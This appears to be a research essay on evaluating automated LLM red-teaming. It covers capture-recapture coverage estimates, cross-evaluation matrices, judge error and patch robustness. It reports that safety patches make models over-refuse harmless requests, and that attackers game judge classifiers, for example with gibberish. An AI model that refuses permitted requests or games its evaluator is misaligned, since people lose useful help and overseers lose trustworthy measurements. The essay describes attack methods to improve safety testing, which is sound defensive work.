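This method is called *capture-recapture*. In a cross-evaluation matrix, attacker A makes the first catch, and the patch marks it. Attacker B makes the second catch, and the prompts that the patch blocks are the marked fish. Their share of B's catch, m / n2, estimates A's discovery coverage, n1 / N.

The design is attractive because it estimates the blocked share directly from success rates, so nobody has to identify the failure modes. For the same reason, the matrix can estimate only that fraction and not N itself.

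The method gives the correct answer in a simple case. Suppose a model has 100 failure modes, all equally easy to find. A finds 60 and B finds 40. If they search independently, 60% of B's modes, or 24, should also be among A's. A's patch then blocks 24 of the 40 modes B found, which correctly puts A's coverage at 60%. The formula also recovers the total number of failure modes, 60 × 40 / 24 = 100.

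Now suppose that 50 of the 100 modes are easy to find and 50 are hard. A and B each find 45 easy modes and 5 hard ones, so each has a true coverage of 50%. Their expected overlap is 45 × 45 / 50 = 40.5 among the easy modes and 5 × 5 / 50 = 0.5 among the hard ones, or 41 in total. A's patch would therefore be expected to block 41 of the 50 modes B found, giving a coverage estimate of 82% instead of 50%. That estimate implies a total of about 61 modes, so it misses about 39 of the 100, nearly all of them hard.

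The size of the error has a simple formula. Let p be the chance that A finds a given mode and q the chance that B finds it. If the two searches are otherwise independent, the expected blocked share is approximately:

average p + covariance of p and q / average q

The first term is A's true expected coverage, and the second is the error. In the example, the average of each is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.16, so the error is 0.16 / 0.5, or 32 percentage points. The error is positive when both attackers favor the same modes and negative when each favors modes the other neglects. The table below gives both cases and four variations.

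| Situation | A finds | B finds | Expected overlap | Estimate of A's coverage | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equally findable modes | 60 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 60% |
| Both attackers favor easy modes | 45 easy, 5 hard | 45 easy, 5 hard | 41 | 82% | 50% |
| Only A favors easy modes | 45 easy, 5 hard | 25 easy, 25 hard | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| A favors easy modes, B hard ones | 45 easy, 5 hard | 5 easy, 45 hard | 9 | 18% | 50% |
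| B starts from A's prompts and finds the same modes | 50 at random | the same 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 equally findable modes and 100 that neither can reach | 60 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 30% |

In the third row, the estimate is right even though A's search is badly skewed, because B's search is not. So only the test attacker has to be representative. In the fifth row, B's finds taken on their own are a fair sample of all the modes, but the estimate fails because B copied A. This is why premise 2 is needed as well as premise 1.

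### Whether real attackers fit the premises

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning are unlikely to sample failure modes evenly, because their training rewards any attack that works. Yun and colleagues report that even methods designed for variety mostly exploit modes that are easy to find and rarely reach those where reward is scarce. The three sample prompts they print from an ordinary GFlowNet all concern one subject and fall in one harm category, privacy. If most attackers in a matrix behave like this, the second row of the table above is closer to the truth than the first, and the blocked shares overstate coverage.

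A GFlowNet would sample failure modes unevenly even if its training worked perfectly, because it samples prompts in proportion to their reward. The reward here combines the judge's score with the prompt's likelihood under a reference language model. A failure mode that a thousand ordinary phrasings can trigger therefore gets far more of the sample than one that needs an odd phrasing, even if the second is more harmful.

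Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets a similar requirement for safety tests in general: the test inputs must represent the inputs the model will receive in deployment. Kaur adds that, besides the model itself, a measured harm rate always depends on how testers elicit responses, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of these four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

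It is also doubtful that the attackers are independent. In the main experiment by Yun and colleagues, all six are built on the same small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two of them draw on the same pair of published prompt collections, and the four that learn from feedback get it from the same judge. The first of the five rounds of their own attacker, Active Attacks, happens before any patching and is a shortened version of the GFlowNet search it is later tested against. Its patch stops nearly all of GFlowNet's prompts, as one would expect from this overlap, but this is little evidence about the modes that neither method looks for.

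Readers can use any published table to partly check the premises. If premises 1 to 3 hold, every off-diagonal cell for A's patch estimates A's coverage, so the blocked shares should agree apart from noise. In the table by Kwon and colleagues, GFlowNet's patch blocks almost 100% of PPO's success, 76% of Stable-GFlowNet's and 60% of Jailbreak-R1's. These figures cannot all be GFlowNet's coverage of one vulnerability set with one weighting. PPO's figure is the least informative because PPO had only about three unique attacks to block.

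Jailbreak-R1 is the attacker least related to the others, since its developers trained a larger model against other targets. GFlowNet's patch and Stable-GFlowNet's patch both block a smaller share of its attacks than of any other attacker's (93% for Stable-GFlowNet's). This fits the suspicion that related attackers inflate each other's apparent coverage, but the evidence is weak because only about 75 of Jailbreak-R1's 1,024 prompts worked on the original target, and the safety data that Kwon and colleagues added to every patch probably blocked some of those.

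### Near-copies

Agreement between columns does not prove that the premises hold, because an attacker and its copies always produce matching columns. For example, in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that distinguishes manipulated photographs of faces from clean ones. They trained it on one type of attack at a time and tested it on all eight types in their study.

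All eight attacks use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the target model's output. Most are variations on FGSM, which moves every pixel one small step in the most damaging direction. BIM repeats the step several times, PGD does the same from a random starting point, and MIM adds momentum. The eighth, TIPIM, is less closely related and was designed to mask the identity of a face.

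The detector trained only on PGD correctly identified 99.2% to 99.9% of images for each of the six attacks more closely related to PGD, and 96.5% for TIPIM. Its average over all seven unfamiliar attacks was 99.3%, which barely reflects the lower score on TIPIM. The gap is wider on macro-F1, which gives clean and manipulated images equal weight regardless of how many there are of each. The detector's macro-F1 was above 97% on the six related attacks but 89% on TIPIM. The detector trained on FGSM scored 84% on TIPIM.

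Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as strong generalization to unknown attacks. In capture-recapture terms, though, six of the seven tests are close to repeat catches of the same fish. Only the TIPIM column gives much information about what the detector misses, and even TIPIM is not consistently different from the other tests. At a second attack strength, the PGD-trained detector scored almost 99% macro-F1 on it. Adding more attacks closely related to PGD would raise the average further without testing anything new. Researchers who build game-playing AI had the same problem with their own tables and devised weightings in which duplicates don't count extra.

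### What no attacker can reach

The last row of the table of cases is the hardest to address. A failure mode that no attacker in the matrix can find changes no cell, so the matrix would look the same however many such modes the model had.

Software testers know this limit from *fuzzers*, which automatically generate inputs and feed them to a program to try to make it crash. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) defines a fuzzer's reachable coverage as the number of code elements in its search space, and notes that the fuzzer cannot find bugs in code outside that space.

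In the main red-teaming matrices, every attacker's search is limited in the same way. Each attempt is a single prompt with no follow-up, and an automatic classifier scores the model's response. Kwon and colleagues state that they restrict their setup to one query at a time. Every column therefore omits failures that take a long conversation to produce and harms the classifier does not recognize, so a blocked share of 99% does not account for either.

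### Counting clusters and categories

Other methods of assessing a search's coverage make different assumptions, and some would complement a matrix. The simplest count the distinct things an attacker has found, without estimating what the attacker missed.

One such count is the number of unique attacks, for which Kwon and colleagues group prompts whose similarity exceeds a threshold of 0.7. They acknowledge that the count is sensitive to the clustering settings. When they raised the threshold, most attackers' counts soon leveled off, while those of the two GFlowNets kept climbing, so the size of Stable-GFlowNet's lead depends on the threshold. A cluster of similar prompts is also not necessarily a separate failure mode, because differently worded requests may succeed for the same reason, and one flaw in the model can then produce dozens of clusters.

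An advantage of measuring coverage by harm category is that the total number of categories is known. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "Coverage Score", which is the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the attacker found something. But one successful prompt in each category would be enough for the maximum score. Yun and colleagues use a somewhat stricter measure. They give each prompt a code for its category and average the distance between codes, which amounts to the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall in different categories. This score is higher when prompts are spread evenly across categories, but it still doesn't measure how much of each category remains unexplored.

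Both kinds of count work with adaptive attackers because neither requires assumptions about how the attacker searched. But they either measure only the numerator of the coverage fraction or divide it by a total so coarse that a complete score means little.

### Overlap between inspectors

Capture-recapture has already been used on software. Two or more inspectors read the same code separately, and the overlap between their lists of faults gives an estimate of the total number of faults, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe. As with the fish pond, the method relies on the assumptions that the inspectors work independently and that all faults are about equally easy to spot. If some faults are obvious and others subtle, the lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low, as with the easy and hard modes.

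This method tolerates one kind of adaptive search. An inspector may follow up clues and change tactics midway, because the formula uses only the final lists. The method still requires that inspectors not learn from one another and that their final lists not be skewed the same way. A cross-evaluation matrix tolerates the same kind of adaptation. Adaptive attackers cause problems in a matrix because of where their searches tend to end up.

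Unlike the matrix, the inspection method requires someone to decide which faults on two lists are the same, but it produces an actual list of faults and an estimated total. Researchers could do the same for language models by sorting two attackers' successful prompts into failure modes and counting the overlap directly. The problems with premises 1 and 2 would remain, but the argument would no longer depend on the patch or premise 3.

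### Good-Turing estimates

A different approach needs only one search. Suppose a tester has drawn n samples and sorted them into types. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next sample will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by n. This way of sampling will probably find little more if almost every type has turned up repeatedly, but it will probably find more if many types have turned up only once.

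*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. A test input corresponds to an individual animal, and its path through the program corresponds to the animal's species. Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species already found carry almost all the information about the species not yet found.

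In the main example, a fuzzer called AFL ran for a week on an image-processing library. After 12 hours it had generated 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about 447 / 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. To estimate the total number of paths, Böhme used a formula known as Chao1, which also takes the number of types seen exactly twice:

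estimated total ≈ types found + (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice)

With 70 paths seen twice, the estimated total was about 6,370 paths, of which the fuzzer had found 77.6%. The same data imply that more than 99.999% of the inputs it generates would follow a path it had already seen. Both figures measure coverage, but the first counts every path equally, while the second weights each path by how often the fuzzer takes it.

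After 24 hours, the estimated total had dropped to roughly 5,200, but the fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week. The 24-hour estimate was therefore too low, and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

Good-Turing assumes that the samples are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same. Under that condition the method comes with a guarantee, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states in a convenient form. With N samples and probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most:

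1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 1,024 prompts, the usual number in a red-teaming matrix, the bound at 95% confidence is about 16 percentage points. This is a worst-case bound, so the typical error should be smaller.

Many fuzzers break the assumption by design. They keep inputs that reach new code and build on them, so the probability of finding a particular error rises during the search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) explains this effect and calls it *adaptive bias*. The effect also appeared in the original study. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the library's statements, and the extrapolation predicted 71.7% at fifteen minutes. Actual coverage was 83.3%, because AFL had built on inputs it found in between.

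Attempts to correct for adaptive bias have had mixed results. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators on fuzzers that learn as they go. One underestimated the chance of a new discovery by at least a factor of 100 on every program, and the other two overestimated it by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. Underestimating is more dangerous because it can lead a tester to stop early.

Evaluations differ on whether estimates of the total number of reachable code elements are too low or too high. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that existing estimators systematically underestimate the total. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), by much the same group, describes such estimators as unstable and often too high. The first paper is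 a plan for an experiment on programs whose true totals are known, which should help settle the question.

Red-teaming attackers also learn as they search, so a simple Good-Turing estimate from their training logs isn't valid. Once training stops, the attacker is a fixed distribution, and the 1,024 prompts that researchers draw from it are independent samples. Good-Turing would then be valid, but it would only estimate how likely that attacker's next prompt is to be a new attack. If the attacker had collapsed onto a single attack, no attack would appear exactly once in the sample, so the estimate would be zero and could be mistaken for complete coverage.

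The result also depends on how researchers sort prompts into types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Good-Turing to language-model outputs and groups them by their wording. Paraphrases then count as separate types, which raises the number of types seen only once, so the paper treats its curves as upper bounds on what remains. Overestimating what remains is safer than underestimating it when a developer is deciding whether to stop searching.

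A patch may also need more than one example of a failure before it works. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea from situations a machine-learning system has never encountered to those it has encountered too rarely to handle reliably.

### Sampling from users

Good-Turing estimates from a fuzzer or an attacker weight each failure by how often a machine triggers it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the same formula to users' reports from a software trial. Each report is a draw from the user population, and the number of defects reported exactly once, divided by the total number of reports, estimates the chance that a user will encounter a defect that testing missed.

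They call this an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true risk averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true risk in only 53% of trials. With 100 reports, it was at least as high in 89% of trials.

The method assumes that reports are independent and record real encounters, including repeated encounters with the same defect. A deduplicated list would make every defect appear to have occurred once. The method also assumes that future users resemble those in the trial. This assumption is reasonable for people who run into failures by accident, but not for attackers who study the patched model and change their approach.

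Users could still supply a second catch that is close to a random sample, which is what the matrix most lacks. A developer could collect a random sample of real conversations in which the unpatched model misbehaved and replay them against each patched model. The share blocked would estimate the patch's coverage, weighted by how often each vulnerability comes up in use. There is less reason to think that any trained attacker in the current tables is representative, so one column of user data might be more useful than several additional attackers.

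It would still provide little evidence about rare failures, which may be the most harmful. Kaur calculates what a developer can learn from a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful responses. Such a result multiplies the odds that the model fails once in 1,000 prompts, rather than once in 2,000, by only 0.77. Finding rare failures requires a search that targets them, and Kaur leaves open how far adaptive searches could improve on this figure.

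## Why a blocked attack may not be a closed vulnerability

The share of attacks blocked measures coverage only if the patch stops attacks by removing the weaknesses behind them. A patched model can also score well because it refuses almost everything, or because it recognizes the wording of the attacks it trained on. The judge may miss the harm in its responses, or nobody may have looked for new attacks since the patch. The published matrices do not rule out any of these explanations.

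### Refusing too much

A model that refused every prompt would have a defense rate of 100% across its row. Patching pushes a model toward refusing everything, because every attack prompt the model trains on is paired with a refusal.

Yun and colleagues checked for side effects with six benchmarks of general ability, including school science questions (ARC), general knowledge (MMLU) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8k). The model patched with their attacker's prompts scored slightly higher than the original on five and about half a point lower on the sixth. Kwon and colleagues used only MMLU to rule out broad refusal.

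Such scores are a poor measure of *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, because benchmark questions don't resemble attacks. A patched model might solve a word problem about apples but refuse to tell someone which household cleaners are unsafe to mix. A multiple-choice test can miss even constant refusal, because evaluators often score it by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, without having the model write a response. Neither paper reports a test of over-refusal.

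Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, show that capability benchmarks can miss large differences in how often models refuse harmless requests. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the responses in the safety examples. The first model's safety responses opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, while the second's gave only the reason. Both models complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. On two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the first model complied with about 40%, while the second complied with 71% and 60%. The first model refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. Yet it averaged 54.1% on six capability benchmarks, four of which Yun and colleagues also used, and the second model averaged 53.3%.

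A third version, trained only on the stock refusal, complied with 44% to 48% of the harmless lookalikes. Of the three, it is the closest to the patches that Kwon and colleagues describe. But Kim and Kim started from base models with no earlier chat training, so a patch on a finished chat model may behave differently.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested something closer to a matrix patch. They fine-tuned two finished Llama-3 chat models, each on about 1,200 attack prompts paired with the model's own safe responses. In some runs they added an equal number of harmless prompts written like attacks, paired with helpful answers. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on held-out prompts. The last column applies the blocked-share formula to the harmless lookalikes, using the number the model answered before and after fine-tuning.

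| Fine-tuned on | ASR | Blocked share, attacks | Refusal of harmless lookalikes | Blocked share, harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 11.5% | | 22.4% | |
| Hardest attack prompts | 2.1% | 0.82 | 83.8% | 0.79 |
| Random attack prompts | 3.1% | 0.73 | 78.6% | 0.72 |
| Hardest attack prompts and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 0.56 | 49.0% | 0.34 |
| Random attack prompts and harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 0.31 | 30.0% | 0.10 |

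After training on attack prompts alone, the model blocked harmless lookalikes almost as often as attacks, which suggests that it had mainly learned what an attack looks like. Its refusal rate on plain harmless requests also rose from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary prompts left that rate almost unchanged, so the attack data must be responsible for the increase. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, though all the results come from one model family.

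A cross-evaluation matrix ranks patches by ASR alone, which puts the first patch in the table at the top and the last at the bottom. This ranking leaves out how well each patch separates harmful from harmless prompts, which the two patches that included harmless examples do best.

Some of the attack prompts are also harmless. For Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues print an ordinary question about the treatment of choice for tetanus. Llama Guard 2 lists specialized medical, legal and financial advice as a category of harm, so a correct answer can count as a successful attack, and the patch then trains the model to refuse the question. In the printed sample for Qwen, this question is the only example of specialized advice, one of the six harm categories credited to Active Attacks. The samples for other target models include requests for the laws against attacking people in Spain and for help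 keeping other users off one's own network.

Prompts of this kind also appear elsewhere in jailbreak research. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of test prompts meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answers such prompts looks unsafe, so a patch that stops it from answering looks like an improvement.

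The Qwen table contains a hint of broad refusal. REINFORCE's printed prompts are all about how to get into a secure network, while GFlowNet's are all about how to find out where someone is or lives. Yet the patch built from REINFORCE's prompts blocked 87% of GFlowNet's success. A few refusals may be enough to revive the general caution a chat model learned in its original training, which would be welcome, or the model may now refuse any short question that sounds slightly suspicious. Either way, the 87% figure greatly overstates what REINFORCE had found.

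Over-refusal cannot explain the whole table, because the model with GFlowNet's patch still answered almost a third of the prompts from Active Attacks instead of refusing them. Over-refusal is most a concern for the patches that blocked nearly every attack.

### A column of harmless prompts

Researchers could measure over-refusal by adding a column of harmless prompts to the matrix. They would run the same prompts on the original model and every patched model, and report how often each one refused. This requires no further training, so it would take very little compute compared with the rest of the experiment.

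The column should include both plain requests and lookalikes, because Gupta and colleagues' results differ so much between the two. The lookalikes should also match the attacks in style. Yun and colleagues limit attack prompts to 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so short questions like the one about the balloon would be a better comparison than long role-play scenarios. Ideally, someone would take a sample of each attacker's prompts and write a harmless counterpart to each one, on the same subject and in similar words.

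The judge for this column has to recognize refusals, which is a different task from recognizing harm. Kim and Kim used a large language model as the judge, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures to comply, so a model got no credit for technically answering without giving anything useful.

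### Learning the wording

A patch can also be too narrow. A model trained on a thousand prompts may learn to refuse those phrasings but still answer the same request in other words, so the vulnerability remains even though the listed attacks fail.

An early demonstration, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), found that many leading models of the time refused harmful requests but often answered them when they were rephrased in the past tense. Adding past-tense examples to the fine-tuning data largely fixed this, but that doesn't show that the models would refuse other rewordings.

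The models trained by Kim and Kim show a similar gap. Their three versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% to 3% of the plainly worded requests in AdvBench, but with 17% to 24% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, many of which disguise a harmful request. The two sets contain different requests, so the disguise may account for only part of the difference.

Gupta and colleagues found much wider generalization. Their models were trained only on prompts from WildJailbreak but also became more resistant to attacks from another collection, WildGuardMix. The 8-billion-parameter model's ASR on WildGuardMix fell from 3.2% to under 1%. However, both collections contain long prompts with elaborate framing, and the same models refused most harmless prompts of that kind.

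These results are compatible if fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse based on surface features such as keywords, sentence patterns and role-play framing. Kim and Kim similarly found that stock refusals made models rely more on superficial cues. A patched model that relied on such cues would refuse harmless prompts that contain them and answer harmful prompts that don't, and an average ASR may hide both errors.

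Narrow learning can also make an attacker look worse than it is. In Lee and colleagues' table, the plain GFlowNet's success rate barely fell after its own patch. GFlowNet had clearly found those attacks, but the patch did not block them. Anyone who read its row as a measure of discovery would wrongly conclude that it had found almost nothing.

The matrix partly tests for narrow learning, since a different attacker provides different wording. If A's patch also stops B's prompts, the model must have learned more than A's exact phrases. This is a fair defense of the method, but it depends on how differently the two attackers write. In the main experiment by Yun and colleagues, all the attackers use the same small language model and write very short prompts. All six of GFlowNet's printed prompts begin with "Research methods to", as does one of the six from Active Attacks.

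A stricter test would be to take prompts that worked on the original model, rewrite them at increasing distance from the original wording, and run every version on the patched model. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, although its subject is over-refusal. A language model rewrites the cues in harmful training prompts at three levels, from a close paraphrase to a summary of the intent without names and details. For attack prompts, someone would also have to check that each rewrite still asks for the same harmful thing. If the defense rate stayed level across the rewrites and the model still answered harmless prompts, that would be good evidence that the patch had closed the failure mode.

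### One judge for the whole table

In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 rewards the attackers, scores every cell, determines which prompts are successful enough to keep, and assigns the harm categories used to measure diversity. If it fails to recognize some kind of harm, the attackers get no reward for eliciting it, so they aren't trained to do so. If an attacker elicits it anyway, the table records a successful defense, so the blind spot can't be detected from the table.

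Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's accuracy limits their method, and that detecting the categories it misses requires a better classifier. None of the attackers in their category comparison produced an attack that Llama Guard 3 labeled as a sex crime. Kwon and colleagues think the classifier labeled such attacks as violent crime instead. But the category counts would look the same if the classifier missed such responses altogether, or if the target model was not vulnerable to these attacks.

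A judge can also raise false alarms, and attackers will exploit them. Kwon and colleagues found that their judge, a classifier, gave gibberish a moderate harmfulness score, typically 0.2 to 0.3. Without a filter for fluent text, both GFlowNet versions they tested optimized for those scores and found no successful attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues work out how such errors affect a measured ASR. Let t be the true success rate, h the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Then, on average:

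measured ASR = h × t + f × (1 − t)

A judge that never raises false alarms and misses the same fraction of harmful responses from every model does not distort the blocked share. Suppose it misses half of them, and a patch cuts the true ASR from 80% to 8%. The measured ASR falls from 40% to 4%, and the blocked share is 0.90 whether it is calculated from the true or the measured ASR.

Comparisons of attack success rate (ASR) can mislead when the judge's errors differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured ASR is 60% for one system and 46% for the other. These figures would arise if the judge flagged 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless responses from the first system, but 76% and 16% from the second. The measured rates differ by 14 points even though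 the two systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

Each row of a cross-evaluation matrix is a different model, and a patch changes how a model writes. Suppose a patch only teaches the model to apologize before it complies, and this lowers the judge's detection rate from 90% to 45%. The measured ASR halves, giving a blocked share of 0.50, although the weakness is still open. This concern is realistic because *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal wording in a harmful response can lead safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, to label it harmless.

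Response length can also affect the measured ASR. Yun and colleagues cut off the target model after 30 tokens, so the judge scores only the first sentence or two. If a patched model opens with a warning and then complies, the compliance may come after the cutoff. The limit does keep length roughly equal across rows, which is useful because Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that measured ASRs fall as responses get longer. They think this may reflect changes in the judge's accuracy.

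Comparisons with human labels suggest that judges vary widely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges, including Llama Guard 3, against 6,642 human labels of responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. The test was unusually hard, however, because people labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most obvious refusals. For the same reason, the test provides little evidence about harm that judges miss.

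Other checks sampled both flagged and unflagged responses. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts reviewed 270 responses and found 26 harmful ones that the judge had missed, or about 13% of all the harmful responses, based on the published error rates. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tested a defense for models that take spoken input, annotators reviewed 500 responses and found only 3 missed cases but 43 false alarms. That sample pooled responses from defended and undefended models, so it does not show whether the judge's errors changed with the defense, and a matrix comparing defenses could be misleading if they did.

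Two judges can even disagree about whether a model is becoming safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) followed models through five rounds of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. For the smallest model, which has about a billion parameters, Llama Guard's scores often showed harm falling over time, while scores from a second evaluator, which looks for refusals, showed compliance rising. The main target model in both Qwen tables is not much larger, so judges might disagree about it too.

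The matrix studies include some checks for errors of this kind. Yun and colleagues repeated their attack on Qwen with a different classifier, HarmAug-Guard, and Active Attacks still had a higher success rate than GFlowNet (87.35% vs. 82.03%). (The same 87.35% and standard deviation also appear in their table for another experiment, so one of the entries may be a copying error.) But this comparison and Kwon and colleagues' check with ShieldGemma cover only the unpatched target, so they don't show how a second judge would score the patched models.

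Researchers who have saved the models' responses could rescore every cell with another judge without any new training. They could also have people label a sample from each row and estimate the judge's two error rates for each patched model. This would follow Chouldechova and colleagues, who recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and attack method. In a row with almost no successful attacks, people should mostly label responses the judge classified as harmless, since any harm it missed will be among them.

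### Old attacks and new ones

A fixed attacker uses prompts that worked before the patch, and a cell in the matrix shows whether they still work. Someone who wants to misuse the patched model will discard the prompts that fail and look for others, as a retrained attacker does.

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a blocked one. If a fixed attacker succeeds with 30% of its prompts, the patched model is clearly still vulnerable. If it succeeds with none, the model resists those prompts, but an attacker trained on the patched model might still do well.

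The periodic patching in Active Attacks offers some evidence on whether blocking an attack closes the vulnerability. Active Attacks patches the target every 1,000 steps, then starts a new attacker from the same initial model, without its predecessor's store of high-scoring prompts. The default settings produce five attackers, and the last four train against a target that has learned to refuse their predecessors' prompts.

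The collected prompts became more diverse with each round. If the first patch had closed every weakness within reach, the second attacker would have found almost nothing. The gains leveled off after about five rounds, and Yun and colleagues conclude that a small number of rounds is enough.

Diversity could also level off for other reasons. Each new attacker trains for only a fifth of the total steps, and all five share the same starting model, judge and limit on prompt length. By the fifth round, the target may also be refusing so much that there is little left to reward. The curve measures the quality and diversity of the prompts, not a new attacker's success rate against the finished patch, which the published tables do not include.

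The main matrix contains an indirect comparison. GFlowNet's patch on Qwen stopped nearly all of GFlowNet's own prompts but far fewer of those from Active Attacks, which had already searched patched versions of the target. Retraining the attacker does not always help this much. In *FORK*, each new attacker trained against the latest guardrail but improved on the previous attacker by less than five percentage points.

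*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to defend superhuman Go programs against a known attack, in which an opponent gets the program to misjudge a group of stones that forms a loop. The defenses were: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood attackers newly trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same loop attack, so the defenses had blocked particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result for language models, where most of the twelve defenses tested failed against attackers adapted to them.

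Testing with fixed attackers still takes less work than retraining them, since researchers only need to run existing prompts on each patched model. It also makes rows easier to compare, because every patched model is tested against the same attackers, while a retrained attacker may do well or badly by chance.

Retrained attackers are better for learning how safe a patched model is, but fixed attackers are better for estimating how much two searches overlapped. To learn whether A had found what B found, a researcher needs to test the attacks B originally found, because a retrained B would search a different model and find different attacks.

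### A matrix with retrained attackers

Each cell of a matrix could report two ASRs, one for the fixed attacker and one for the same method after retraining on that row's patched model. Every retrained attacker would get the same number of scored attempts, and the paper would state that number, since a longer search might find more successful attacks.

Only four of the six attackers in the experiment by Yun and colleagues would need retraining, because ICL and SFT get no feedback from the target. Training those four against six patched models takes 24 runs per seed. Yun and colleagues report 22.5 hours for one GFlowNet run. At that speed, 24 runs would take about 540 hours, or more than three weeks, if done one after another on the same hardware. Kwon and colleagues report 2 to 2.5 hours per run on a machine with four consumer graphics cards, which would reduce the total to two or three days.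 Retraining a whole matrix therefore takes a lot of compute but is now feasible for small target models.

A partial version would take less computing time. Researchers could retrain only the two or three strongest attackers, and only against the patch with the best row. If that patch failed, its near-perfect defense rates would not mean that the model was safe. In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, one round of Active Attacks lasts 1,000 steps, and a single run of that length should take about four and a half hours.

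Retraining would make the other checks more important. An attacker trained on a heavily patched model has few real successes to learn from, so the judge's mistakes become a larger share of its reward. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that attacks can raise their measured success through such mistakes, either by optimizing against a judge or by sampling so many responses that some trigger a false alarm. The judge that scores the table should therefore differ from the one that rewards the attackers. The column of harmless prompts is still necessary, because a model that refuses everything will defeat a retrained attacker as easily as a fixed one.

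Suppose a patched model passes the harmless column, and a fixed attacker succeeds with 2% of its prompts. If the retrained attacker reaches 40%, the patch mostly blocked old prompts. If it reaches only 3%, that method could find little more with that budget and judge. The 3% result is much better evidence of a closed vulnerability than the 2% alone, although a different method might still succeed.

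## Asymmetric dominance: when a patch works in one direction only

Attacker A *dominates* attacker B when the patch built from A's prompts stops nearly all of B's attacks, while the patch built from B's prompts lets many of A's through. In the notation used earlier, a(B|A) is close to zero and a(A|B) is well above zero. A looser definition requires only that a(A|B) be greater than a(B|A).

Asymmetric dominance is better evidence than any single cell in the matrix. Over-refusal or a lenient judge can produce a low success rate, but neither can explain a large gap between the two patches if it affects both equally. The pattern also depends partly on successful attacks, which are stronger evidence than blocked ones.

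### A model with two sets

A simple model shows when dominance means that A found more failure modes than B. Suppose A finds |A| modes and B finds |B|, with o in common. Each attacker spreads its prompts evenly over the modes it found, and every prompt works on the unpatched target. Each patch closes exactly the modes its attacker found.

B's patch closes o of A's modes and leaves |A| − o open, and A's patch does the same to B. The success rates are therefore:

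a(A|B) = 1 − o / |A|

a(B|A) = 1 − o / |B|

The gap between them is:

a(A|B) − a(B|A) = o × (|A| − |B|) / (|A| × |B|)

In this model, if the two attackers' sets of modes overlap at all, the one that found more modes has the higher success rate, so the asymmetry shows which attacker discovered more. If the sets don't overlap, both attackers succeed every time and the table can't be used to rank them.

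Suppose A finds 50 modes, B finds 20, and they share 18. Then 64% of A's prompts succeed against B's patch, but only 10% of B's prompts succeed against A's patch.

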